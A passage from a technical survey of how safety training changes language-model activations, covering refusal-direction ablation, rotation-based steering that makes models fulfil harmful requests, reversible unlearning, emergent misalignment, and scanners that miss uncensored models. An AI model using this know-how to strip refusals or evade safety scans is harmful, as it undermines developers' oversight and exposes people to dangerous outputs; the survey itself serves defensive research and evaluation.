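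| Perturbed embeddings | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own direction. The effect is clear when the LAT model is compared with the model trained on perturbed embeddings, but the difference from the original model, 16.9 against 20.4 percent, is within the margin of error.

The LAT model's direction was the most effective one to ablate in all three models, including the original model, where it worked better than the model's own direction. This suggests that LAT made an existing feature easier to estimate and did not simply create a new one. Ablating the original model's direction left the LAT model refusing 25.8 percent of requests, while ablating its own left it refusing 16.9 percent, so the direction did shift. An attacker who reused the original direction would underestimate how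 easily ablation breaks the LAT model.

There was little sign of relocation to other layers. Ablation worked best with directions from layer 14 in all three models, although the LAT model gave unusually many invalid responses when the directions came from layers 2 to 4. Each result comes from a single version of one model, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### Removing refusal while training it

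Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search for a perturbation with ablation of the refusal direction. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that all four kinds of jailbreak they examined moved activations away from the refusal direction. Restoring the component along that direction made the jailbreaks largely ineffective.

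They therefore trained models to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction removed. Every four training steps, they recomputed the direction at each layer as the difference between the mean activations on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Like refitting a probe, this keeps the direction up to date as the model changes. They then ablated the recomputed directions on a random share of the harmful requests.

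Ablation removes the entire component along the refusal direction, so a model can't resist it by making its activations larger. If the refusal direction is the first coordinate, ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4) and (15, 20) into (0, 20). A bounded attack that can subtract at most 4 would only reduce the 15 to 11.

Yu and colleagues argue that ablation also approximates the worst possible perturbation. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random vectors of the same length and found that refusal directions from the last few layers did nearly the most damage. This is a weak test because, as Miyato and colleagues note, a random vector in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient and so has little effect.

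ReFAT could have its own shortcut. Suppose harmful requests normally score 8 along the refusal direction and harmless ones score 2. Training sets some harmful scores to exactly 0 and never changes the harmless ones. The model could learn to refuse whenever the score is 0, which detects the ablation rather than the harm. Yu and colleagues left out the correction that would set the score to 2 because it slowed training and brought little improvement. They included it in their test, so this shortcut would not have helped there, and ReFAT still worked.

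The table compares attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, in percent. The LAT model is the one that Sheshadri and colleagues released.

| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| LAT | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| ReFAT | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 |

LAT did better than ReFAT without an attack and against GCG, but it gave little protection against ablation. Norm inflation would produce this result, because larger activations make a bounded perturbation relatively weaker but don't protect against an attack without a bound. A bound that was too small from the start would produce the same result, and only measuring the activation norms could distinguish the two explanations. ReFAT's advantage against ablation is also unsurprising, because it was trained on that attack.

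Ablation still affected the ReFAT model's tone. The model often opened with a friendly phrase, as the original model did under ablation, but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. Apparently, the refusal direction still influenced how the answer began, but the decision to refuse had come to rely on other information as well.

Some GCG prompts still succeeded, often by making the model answer in another language or in an unfamiliar style of English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the instructions they used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform, and recommend a more varied set.

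## Activation steering, during use and during training

In activation steering, developers add a vector to a model's activations because they want its effect, whereas latent adversarial training adds one so that the model learns to resist it. To get this steering vector, developers run the model on two contrasting sets of examples, such as harmless and harmful texts, and subtract the second set's mean activation from the first's. Adding the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, pushes the model towards the behaviour in the first set.

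Developers can add a steering vector every time the model runs, train the weights to reproduce its effect, or add it during training and remove it afterwards. Steering only at run time doesn't change the weights, so the model can't adapt to the vector, and removing the vector restores the original model exactly. With either training method, the weights can change to compensate for the vector or represent its concept elsewhere.

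### One strength for every token

Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025), in *SAFESTEER*, steered models away from unsafe answers with a separate vector for each category of harm. On Llama-3-8B, vectors computed from matched harmful and harmless questions cut the share of unsafe answers from 80 percent or more to zero in all three categories tested. The answers also became less coherent; in the hate and violence category, for example, the coherence rating fell from 2.97 to 1.87. Vectors that used general instructions as the harmless examples also cut unsafe answers to zero but reduced coherence less, and in one category they improved it.

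Some of this damage may come from using the same strength for every activation. Let x be an activation with norm r, s a steering direction of length 1, c the cosine between them and α the strength. Steering replaces x with x + αs, whose squared norm is

‖x + αs‖² = r² + 2αrc + α²

Adding αs therefore changes both the norm and the direction of an activation, by amounts that depend on the activation. Suppose s is the unit vector along the first coordinate and α is 5. The activation (0, 5) becomes (5, 5), which is 41 percent longer and turned by 45 degrees. The activation (0, 50) becomes (5, 50), which is only 0.5 percent longer and turned by less than 6 degrees. An activation that points partly away from s can get shorter, as when (−3, 4) becomes (2, 4).

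*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that activation norms in Qwen2.5-7B tend to grow from layer to layer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that norms also vary between texts at the same layer, especially in Gemma models. A steering strength that suits one layer or token may therefore be far too weak or too strong for another.

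### Turning activations without lengthening them

Vu and Nguyen's method rotates activations and keeps their length. It works in a fixed plane with two perpendicular axes, b₁ and b₂. The first axis is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, and the second captures how that difference varies across layers. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in the plane, steering to the angle θ gives

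h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Suppose the first two coordinates form the steering plane. Steering the activation (3, 4, 12) to an angle of 0 gives (5, 0, 12), which preserves the norm of 13 and the third coordinate. But (4, −3, 12) also becomes (5, 0, 12). Steering gives every activation the same angle, so it overwrites anything the angle encoded.

Vu and Nguyen tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, changing the rotation angle in steps of 10 degrees. The models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations with a positive component along the first axis, mostly preserved scores on general tests, except in Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse between 160 and 280 degrees. Without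 the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) rotates activations only at layers where harmful and harmless prompts have average scores of opposite sign. It turns each activation by the same angle, which preserves differences within the plane, whereas Angular Steering turns all activations to the same final position. The table gives the percentage of 104 harmful requests that two models fulfilled after steering away from refusal, and their percentage scores on 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K.

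| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful requests | Qwen2.5-3B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 85 | 0.0 | 88 |
| Directional ablation | 32.7 | 86 | 52.9 | 82 |
| Angular Steering | 74.0 | 64 | 51.0 | 0 |
| Adaptive Angular Steering | 77.9 | 88 | 70.2 | 85 |
| Selective Steering | 77.9 | 88 | 84.6 | 88 |

By the formula above, Angular Steering preserves the norm, yet it destroyed Qwen's arithmetic. Preserving the norm is therefore not enough to keep a model working, and which activations the method rotates matters at least as much. The experiment provides little evidence about how rotation compares with plain addition, because the two methods have identical attack success rates in all eight models, which suggests that Dang and Ngo ran addition as a special case of rotation. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) did compare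 a rotation with a matched addition, and the rotation blocked more harmful requests.

Aparin and Gaintseva separated the effects of direction and norm in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes worked almost as well on activations scaled to norm 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the norm did little better than guessing. The concepts therefore lie mainly in an activation's direction, which supports steering by rotation.

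They then rotated each activation until its cosine with the steering direction reached a target, and multiplied its length by a factor β. At a high target of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while steering worked about as well. At high steering strengths, keeping the length fixed can therefore do more harm than increasing it moderately.

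Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the steered concept. Suppose an activation has a norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the steering direction. Its component orthogonal to that direction then has a norm of 9.95. Rotating the activation to a cosine of 0.7 reduces this to 7.1 if the total norm stays at 10, or to 8.6 if the total norm is also scaled by β = 1.2.

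However, normalisation removes the extra length before the next layer processes the activation. The benefit may instead arise because later layers have less influence on a longer activation, though Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this.

### LUNAR: training one matrix to imitate a steering vector

*LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) unlearns facts by making steering permanent. The goal is for the model to say that it doesn't know the answer, whereas other unlearning methods often produce gibberish or invented facts. The method computes a vector r by subtracting the mean activation on questions about the facts to forget from the mean activation on reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. These prompts are either harmful requests or questions about invented things, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name.

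*TULIP* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, writes the loss with a strength c:

E_f‖a(x) − a₀(x) − c·r‖ + E_r‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖

Here a is the output of one MLP in the model being trained, a₀ is that MLP's output in the original model, and the two averages are over texts to forget and texts to retain. Shen and colleagues train only the MLP's down-projection, the matrix that maps its neurons' activations to the residual stream.

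This loss directly rewards a translation. Suppose two forgotten facts produce the activations (3, 4) and (5, 2), and c·r is (0, 10). The targets are then (3, 14) and (5, 12), which have the same difference as the original activations. LUNAR's loss reaches zero only if that difference is preserved, whereas RMU's requires the two activations to become identical.

The loss also favours a very simple change to the matrix. The change has to add c·r when the neurons respond to a forgotten fact and nothing when they respond to other text. If some direction in the neurons' activity separates the two kinds of text, a rank-one change can do this by adding r in proportion to the activity along that direction.

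#### Results on invented contracts

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on PISTOL, a set of contracts between fictitious companies that models first learn through fine-tuning. They measured success by how many words the model's answers share with the correct ones. Their deviation score is

100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

where F is the overlap on facts to forget and R the overlap on facts to retain, so 0 is the best score. The table compares LUNAR with the strongest competing method, DPO, and with a model fine-tuned only on the facts to retain.

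| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without the facts | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |
| DPO | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

The first row shows a weakness of the score. A model that was never trained on the facts has nothing to forget, yet it scores much worse than LUNAR because its wrong guesses often share words with the right answers, while refusals share few. A low score therefore shows that the model declines to answer, which it could do whether or not it retains the facts. On TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors, LUNAR scored only slightly better than DPO on Llama-2-7B, at 14.9 against 15.2.

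Shen and colleagues checked whether an attacker could reverse the edit. They applied LUNAR to several layers and then subtracted the vector from the activations at each of them. The overlap with the forgotten answers stayed at about zero on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and rose from 0.01 to 0.16 on Qwen2-7B. They think many different activations lead to a refusal, while a correct answer needs precise activations. Training stops before the loss reaches zero, so subtracting the vector doesn't restore the original activations exactly.

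#### What an audit found in the edited matrix

A 2026 audit reached a different conclusion about LUNAR in its basic form, with one edited layer. Using Llama-2-7B and contracts from PISTOL, it compared the edited matrix with the original and found that the difference was close to rank one, as expected from the loss. Ablating the difference's main direction brought the model's accuracy on the forgotten set back up from about 0.05 to 1.00.

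As with RMU, ablation can't add facts to the model, so LUNAR had only masked them. The recovery was more complete than for RMU, which fits the difference between the two loss functions, although the models and the knowledge also differed.

The direction was also easy to find without the original weights. An estimate based only on the edited model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with it, but ablating this estimated direction restored accuracy only to 0.45. Keeping the original model secret would therefore offer limited protection.

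The audit also found signs of relocation when training resumed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy from 0.05 to 0.60, and most of the weight changes were in layers before the edited one. Those layers had apparently learned to produce activations that the edited matrix didn't redirect. The recovery in accuracy is weaker evidence that the facts had survived, because rewarding correct answers also gives the model information about those answers. However, before this training, the model already answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

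The audit was a short project on one model, and synthetic contracts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to recover than knowledge spread through pretraining. It also didn't test the version with several edited layers, which had resisted Shen and colleagues' own attempt at reversal. It is therefore unclear whether editing more layers removes the facts or only hides them in a way that is harder to reverse.

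### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering reverses the usual sign of the vector. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as part of Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. When fine-tuning data would teach an unwanted trait, developers can add that trait's vector during fine-tuning and remove it before deployment. The model then no longer needs to shift along that direction to fit the data, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

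Suppose a model scores 1 for sycophancy and the answers it is trained on score 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they raise the model's score by 4. If a steering vector added during training already raises the score by 4, reducing the loss doesn't require changing the weights in that direction, and removing the vector returns the score to 1.

The method depends on the vector having the right strength. Suppose the model's sycophancy score starts at 1 and the training data calls for 5. If the vector adds 6, the score rises to 7, and training adjusts the weights to subtract 2. Removing the vector then leaves a score of −1. On training examples that call for no extra sycophancy, training adjusts the weights to cancel the whole vector. This compensation is a translation in the direction opposite to the vector, and it stays hidden until the developers switch the vector off. A little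 compensation may be welcome because it makes the model less sycophantic than before, but too much could distort ordinary answers.

### Deleting a concept during training

In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, developers choose directions that represent an unwanted concept and ablate them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. They switch the ablation off at deployment.

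Ablation also removes the unwanted direction from the gradient. If that direction is the first coordinate and the gradient with respect to the ablated activation is (2, 3), the earlier layers receive (0, 3). The matrices that write to the residual stream therefore get no direct gradient along the unwanted direction. When the ablation ends, the activation's component along that direction should be roughly what it was before fine-tuning, apart from side effects of other changes.

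Compensation is less of a worry here, because the later layers never receive the deleted component and the earlier layers receive no gradient for it. Relocation is the greater risk, because if the training data reward the concept, training can create a new copy of it along the second coordinate, much as the background information in Fel and colleagues' bird experiments moved away from a fixed direction. Switching off the ablation would leave that copy in place.

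### How the two methods compare

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran their own versions of both methods in nine experiments with five families of models. Each training set taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one experiment, the models learned from dangerous advice in French about extreme sports. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

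Each model was tested after the intervention was removed. Among the existing methods, preventative steering gave one of the better trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one, averaged over the nine experiments. CAFT did worse. This ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied a lot between experiments.

Three of the experiments used traits that a prompt can't easily bring out. Preventative steering worked against hate speech and writing in a cipher, but failed to suppress sycophancy in a model without instruction training. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, was among the weakest methods in these experiments, and CAFT did only slightly better.

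Riché and colleagues' method supplies the trait through a frozen LoRA adapter, which they remove after training. Their control experiments raise a problem for any method that developers switch off after training. A random adapter of the same size made no difference, but an adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait. They suggest that the model may have learned to show these traits only when that adapter was present. If the same happens with a steering vector, the unwanted trait could seem to be gone when the model has learned to show it only with the vector present. The tests measured behaviour, so they can't show whether preventative steering removed the trait or made it conditional on the vector, or whether CAFT relocated anything.

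### A blocked concept that came back

The clearest evidence of relocation comes from a related method that penalises features instead of deleting them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice, which made 40 percent of its answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 to select 20 features that could both cause this misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one.

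In a new round of fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved beyond its value in the original model in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

ReLU(z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's current strength and z₀ its strength in a frozen copy of the original. If z₀ is 2, a strength of 5 costs 9 and a strength of 1 costs nothing. The penalty affects only training, so there is nothing to switch off afterwards.

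The penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models followed their narrow training task 4 percent less often. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested preventative steering on the same tasks and found a worse trade-off.

These results came from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations: the 20 features had changed their meaning, the layers after layer 20 had learned to work around the penalty, or the misalignment had moved to directions that the features didn't cover.

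The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations well, which is weak evidence against a change in meaning. Misalignment also returned when they froze all the layers after layer 20, so it did not require changes to those layers. When they replaced the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's while it wrote its answers, the misalignment disappeared. The signal must therefore already have been present at that layer, despite the penalty.

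A second search at layer 20 then found different features that could control the misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment consistently lower over the longer training, which is good evidence that the concept had moved to directions the first set missed. CAFT has the same weakness whenever its chosen directions don't cover the whole concept. However, CAFT deletes directions instead of penalising them, which may have a different effect, and a single short round of fine-tuning may end before the concept has moved much.

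## Tests that measure the changed geometry

Some tests take less compute than Ustaomeroglu and Qu's second search. They only run the original and trained models on the same texts and compare their activations. This can show that activations have grown, shifted or rotated, and at which layers, but not whether the model still uses the remaining content.

### Norms and angles

To track norms, the tester runs the original and trained models on three sets of texts: harmful, harmless, and unrelated to the training. At each layer and token position, the tester divides the trained model's activation norm by the original's. If the ratio rises only on harmful text, training has probably added a vector there, as RMU does by design. If it rises equally on all three sets, the whole residual stream may have scaled up, which would weaken the bounded attacks used in latent adversarial training.

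Averaging over positions can hide such changes. Some early tokens act as attention sinks, which attract attention whatever the text is about and have unusual activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) skips the first 16 positions for this reason when fitting one of its tools. Suppose one sink has a norm of 5,000 and the other 99 tokens have norms of 100, for an average of 149. If those 99 norms double, the average rises only 66 percent, to 248.

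Norm tracking catches norm inflation, and it catches translation if the added vector is long. It misses rotation, which preserves length.

The cosine between a token's old and new activations detects rotation and most translations, but not pure scaling. It can also understate a change when activations share a large common component. If training moves an activation from (100, 3) to (100, −3), a feature on the second coordinate has reversed, but the angle between the two activations is only 3.4 degrees. Subtracting the common part, (100, 0), leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3), which point in opposite directions. But subtracting each model's mean also hides a translation, so it is worth computing the angle with and without the subtraction.

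*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of misalignment in reward models, found that one model's activations on harmful answers shared a large common component. The norm of their mean was 98.6 percent of their average norm, so the activations were nearly parallel. Fine-tuning changed the average norm by less than 1 percent, but it moved the cosine between the mean activation and the direction that produces the reward from −0.049 to 0.018. This turn of less than four degrees changed the sign of the inner product, which measuring norms alone would not have revealed.

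### A control run without the safety term

Any further training changes activations, so the effect of the safety term has to be measured against a control run. The control repeats the training with the same data, settings and number of steps, but with the weight of the safety term set to zero. Without a control, Taufeeque and colleagues could have attributed drift to their detector penalty when ordinary reinforcement learning also caused it.

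The baseline can vary between reward models. A control version accounted for about 43 percent of the change in cosine in the model just described, and about 10 percent in another.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used controls to check tools for finding backdoors. One of their models stopped refusing when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. A tool compared this model's weights with the base model's, and the difference pointed to refusal words, which looked like a successful detection. The researchers then trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with a refusal as every answer. In the version trained with low-rank adapters, the tool ranked the refusal words just as high for the control, so it had detected training on refusals, not the backdoor.

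### From the old probe to a new one

Refitting a probe in stages gives more information than refitting it once:

1. Apply the old probe with its old cut-off.
2. Keep its direction but choose a new cut-off.
3. Fit a new probe at the same layer.
4. Fit new probes at every layer and at several token positions.

If the new cut-off restores accuracy, translation is the likely explanation. If it doesn't but a new probe at the same layer works, the feature has probably rotated. If only probes elsewhere work, the model still carries the feature but it no longer shows at the layer the loss targeted, which suggests relocation. Norm inflation may require a new cut-off or a new direction, so identifying it requires measuring the norms.

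If every stage fails, that is evidence of removal, but only for the classifiers tried. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore repeated an analysis of small models on symbolic tasks with a one-hidden-layer network in place of a linear probe. The network scored 0.969 where the linear probe had scored 0.961. It scored only 0.525 where the linear probe had done badly, at 0.560, so the linear probe's failure was not due to its simplicity.

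The choice of text matters as much as the choice of classifier. A new probe may work on the kind of text it was fitted on but fail on other kinds, so it should be tested on other datasets, including text that the trained model wrote. Even then, a high score shows only that the feature is readable. Refitted harmfulness probes scored about the same after failed training as after successful training.

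### How much a probe can learn by itself

A new probe may also succeed by memorising its training data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

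They tested probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network memorised far better than the linear probe but was no better at the real task. Measuring selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

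The random labels must be assigned to something that appears in both the training and test data. If every text gets its own random label and the test uses new texts, no probe can beat guessing, so the control is uninformative. For safety probes, each distinct answer could get one random label. This would show how much of the high probe accuracy that Bullwinkel and colleagues reported on the circuit-broken model could come from recognising answers that appear in both sets.

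A probe might also rely on token position to tell classes of activations apart. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to distinguish activations that led to correct answers from ones that didn't. One of its controls shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B, so they had learned more than position.

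*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation and look little like language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes were given activations from a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. If safety training makes individual words harder to recognise, control accuracy will therefore fall and selectivity will rise, even if the model encodes harmfulness no better than before.

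### What similarity measures ignore

Similarity measures compare two whole sets of activations and return one number. Each measure has invariances, which are changes to the activations that don't affect the number, so it can't detect a shortcut that is one of those changes. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that preprocessing can add invariance to translation, by subtracting the mean, and to uniform scaling, by dividing by the overall size.

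Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that AnchorRep uses in its loss, has all of these invariances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Row i of X is the activation of text i in the original model, and row i of Y is the activation of the same text in the trained model. Both matrices have had their column means subtracted. The norm of a matrix here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

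Suppose the original model represents two harmless texts as (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), and two harmful texts as (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The table shows how three measures respond to different changes. The cosine and distance compare each harmful text's new activation with its old one.

| Change | CKA, all texts | Cosine, harmful texts | Distance, harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations become five times longer | 1 | 1 | 4 |
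| Harmful texts turn to (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| All texts gain (0, 0, 10) | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Only harmful texts gain (0, 0, 10) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Both harmful texts become (0, 0, 0) | 0.97 | Undefined | 1 |

CKA does not detect the first three changes. The cosine detects the rotation and the translations but not the scaling, and the distance detects all of them but does not distinguish between them.

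In the last row, training has erased the difference between the two harmful texts, yet this row has the smallest distance and a CKA of 0.97. That difference accounted for little of the overall variation, so erasing it hardly affects CKA. Adding a long vector to the harmful texts preserves the difference between them but lowers CKA to 68/(8.25 × 100.3), or 0.08. CKA computed this way is therefore not evidence of whether training erased the difference. Computing it on a larger set of harmful texts alone would help, because CKA subtracts the mean of the texts, which would remove the added vector.

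Kornblith and colleagues wanted these invariances because they were comparing networks trained from different random starting points, where the same feature can lie along any direction. *POUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning, also defends CKA as stable under the randomness of training. But a fine-tuned model starts with the original model's coordinates, so a rotation between the two is a meaningful change that CKA doesn't detect.

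Measures that ignore every invertible linear change, such as canonical correlation analysis, discard even more information. They would miss a harmful feature shrinking to a hundredth of its size. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that such a measure can't distinguish between sets of activations whose rank equals the number of texts. With 4,096-dimensional activations and 1,000 texts, it could give any two models the same similarity score to a third.

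CKA also has practical weaknesses. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations. If the original content spans k dimensions and the test uses P examples, strong noise can reduce CKA to the order of √(k/P), or about 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 examples. Too few examples raise CKA, because unrelated activations in thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles, so a small sample can look similarly arranged in any two models. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

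Using several measures with different invariances is safer. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) pairs CKA with the distance that activations move along the first two principal components. Unlike CKA, this distance responds to a translation.

### Harm without much drift

A stress test in *Safety Anchor* shows that fine-tuning can restore harmful abilities even when a model's activations are kept close to those of the safe original. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty on the distance between its activations and the original's across all layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on 500 harmless sentiment examples without the penalty.

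Between steps 120 and 480, the average distance in the harmful run stayed near 35, below that in the harmless run, while the share of harmful answers to 1,000 unseen requests rose from 12 to 59 percent. Any threshold on average distance that flagged the harmful run would also flag the harmless one. Limiting the distance between weights worked no better. The harmful share rose from 8 to 73 percent while that distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

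Although the experiment restored harmful behaviour and safety training tries to remove it, the same lesson about measurement applies. The average distance counts movement in every direction equally, but perhaps only a few directions matter for refusal. The harmless run also used very different text, so its drift is only a rough baseline.

The paper's remedy suggests that the final activation is a better place to measure. The remedy keeps this activation close to the original model's on a few harmful requests. The model computes its next-word probabilities directly from the final activation, so no later layer can compensate for a change there. In tests with mixed harmful and harmless training data, the remedy reduced the average share of harmful answers from 70.7 to 5.7 percent. However, measuring the final activation is close to measuring the output, and it reveals little about what earlier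 layers still hold.

### Equal activations from different networks

More elaborate comparisons of activations have a theoretical limit. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) study image classifiers tested on new kinds of pictures, such as sketches after training on photographs. They prove that any metric that depends only on activations gives the same score to at least one pair of networks in which one is robust and the other is not.

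The proof starts with a robust network and reroutes its computation through other neurons, keeping the activations just before the output the same for every picture of a familiar kind. A metric computed from those activations therefore has the same value for both networks on these pictures. On unfamiliar pictures, the replacement neurons can behave differently, and the rerouted network can fail. For a language model, the unfamiliar input could be a jailbreak or a backdoor trigger missing from the test set.

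The theorem shows that such pairs exist but does not establish how often training produces them. Its proof also covers only the activations before the output, on familiar data. Reading every layer or using more varied inputs might expose the rerouting.

Activation metrics were somewhat predictive of accuracy in practice. Among 48 image classifiers, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.58 with accuracy on new kinds of pictures. The correlation was 0.88 for Banerjee and colleagues' own score, which compares circuits, the small networks of neurons and connections responsible for recognising each class.

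### A scan for modified safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) turned some of these measurements into a scanner that checks published models for modified safety training. Messenger cites a survey that counted 8,608 repositories of models modified this way on one hosting site.

The scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three safety concepts. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. For each concept, the scanner proceeds as follows:

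1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, at layers between 40 and 80 percent of the model's depth.
2. Subtract the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones to get a direction.
3. Divide the gap between the two groups' average scores along that direction by their pooled standard deviation, and keep the layer with the largest result.
4. Pass the model if the separation is above 3.5, and flag it otherwise.
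5. If a trusted original is available, also require a cosine above 0.8 between the two models' directions and a change in separation of less than 20 percent.

A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds. Messenger tested 14 models, seven with ordinary instruction training and seven that had no safety training or had lost it. The scanner classified each model using thresholds set on the other 13 and got 10 right, or 71 percent. Calling every model intact would have scored 50 percent.

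Two of the four errors were arguably problems with the labels. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 was labeled safe, but it had a separation of 1.39 and complied with 95 percent of harmful requests. The other two were clear misses. A version of Gemma-2-9B with its refusal direction removed had a separation of 4.54 and complied with 100 percent of requests, while DarkIdol, an uncensored version of Llama-3.1-8B, had a separation of 5.45 and complied with 97 percent.

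Measuring the separation can't detect a rotation, because the scanner recomputes the direction for each model. Messenger reports that the comparison with the original flags the Gemma model. This is doubtful under the stated rule. At the layer where the original's separation was largest, the cosine was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15 percent, both within the limits. The cosine fell as low as 0.70 at other layers, so checking every layer would flag the model. DarkIdol kept its separation and its direction, and Messenger concludes that scans of this kind can't detect it.

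The measurements were also noisy. Resampling the 16 pairs gave 95 percent intervals with a median width of 3.4, about as large as the passing threshold. Separation correlated with compliance at −0.55 (p = 0.043), but the rank correlation of −0.42 was not significant. The scanner measures separation on the same prompts used to compute the direction, which inflates the separation. Repeating the measurement with random labels on those prompts would show how much separation arises by chance.

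The scan checks whether a model has lost its safety training, so passing it doesn't show that the training removed anything. A circuit-broken model would probably pass easily, whether or not it still contains the harmful content.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Other recent tools look for whatever training changed, without a concept chosen in advance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. At the middle layer, it averages the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five token positions. Each average directly estimates the translation that training causes in activations on ordinary text.

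They applied it to 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking. Decoding the difference into words often revealed what the training was about. A language model with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models, and specific details over 30 times as well. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, so finding no shift doesn't mean that training changed nothing.

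*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for each possible next token instead of their activations. It can therefore complement an activation test, but it cannot detect changes that do not affect the outputs.

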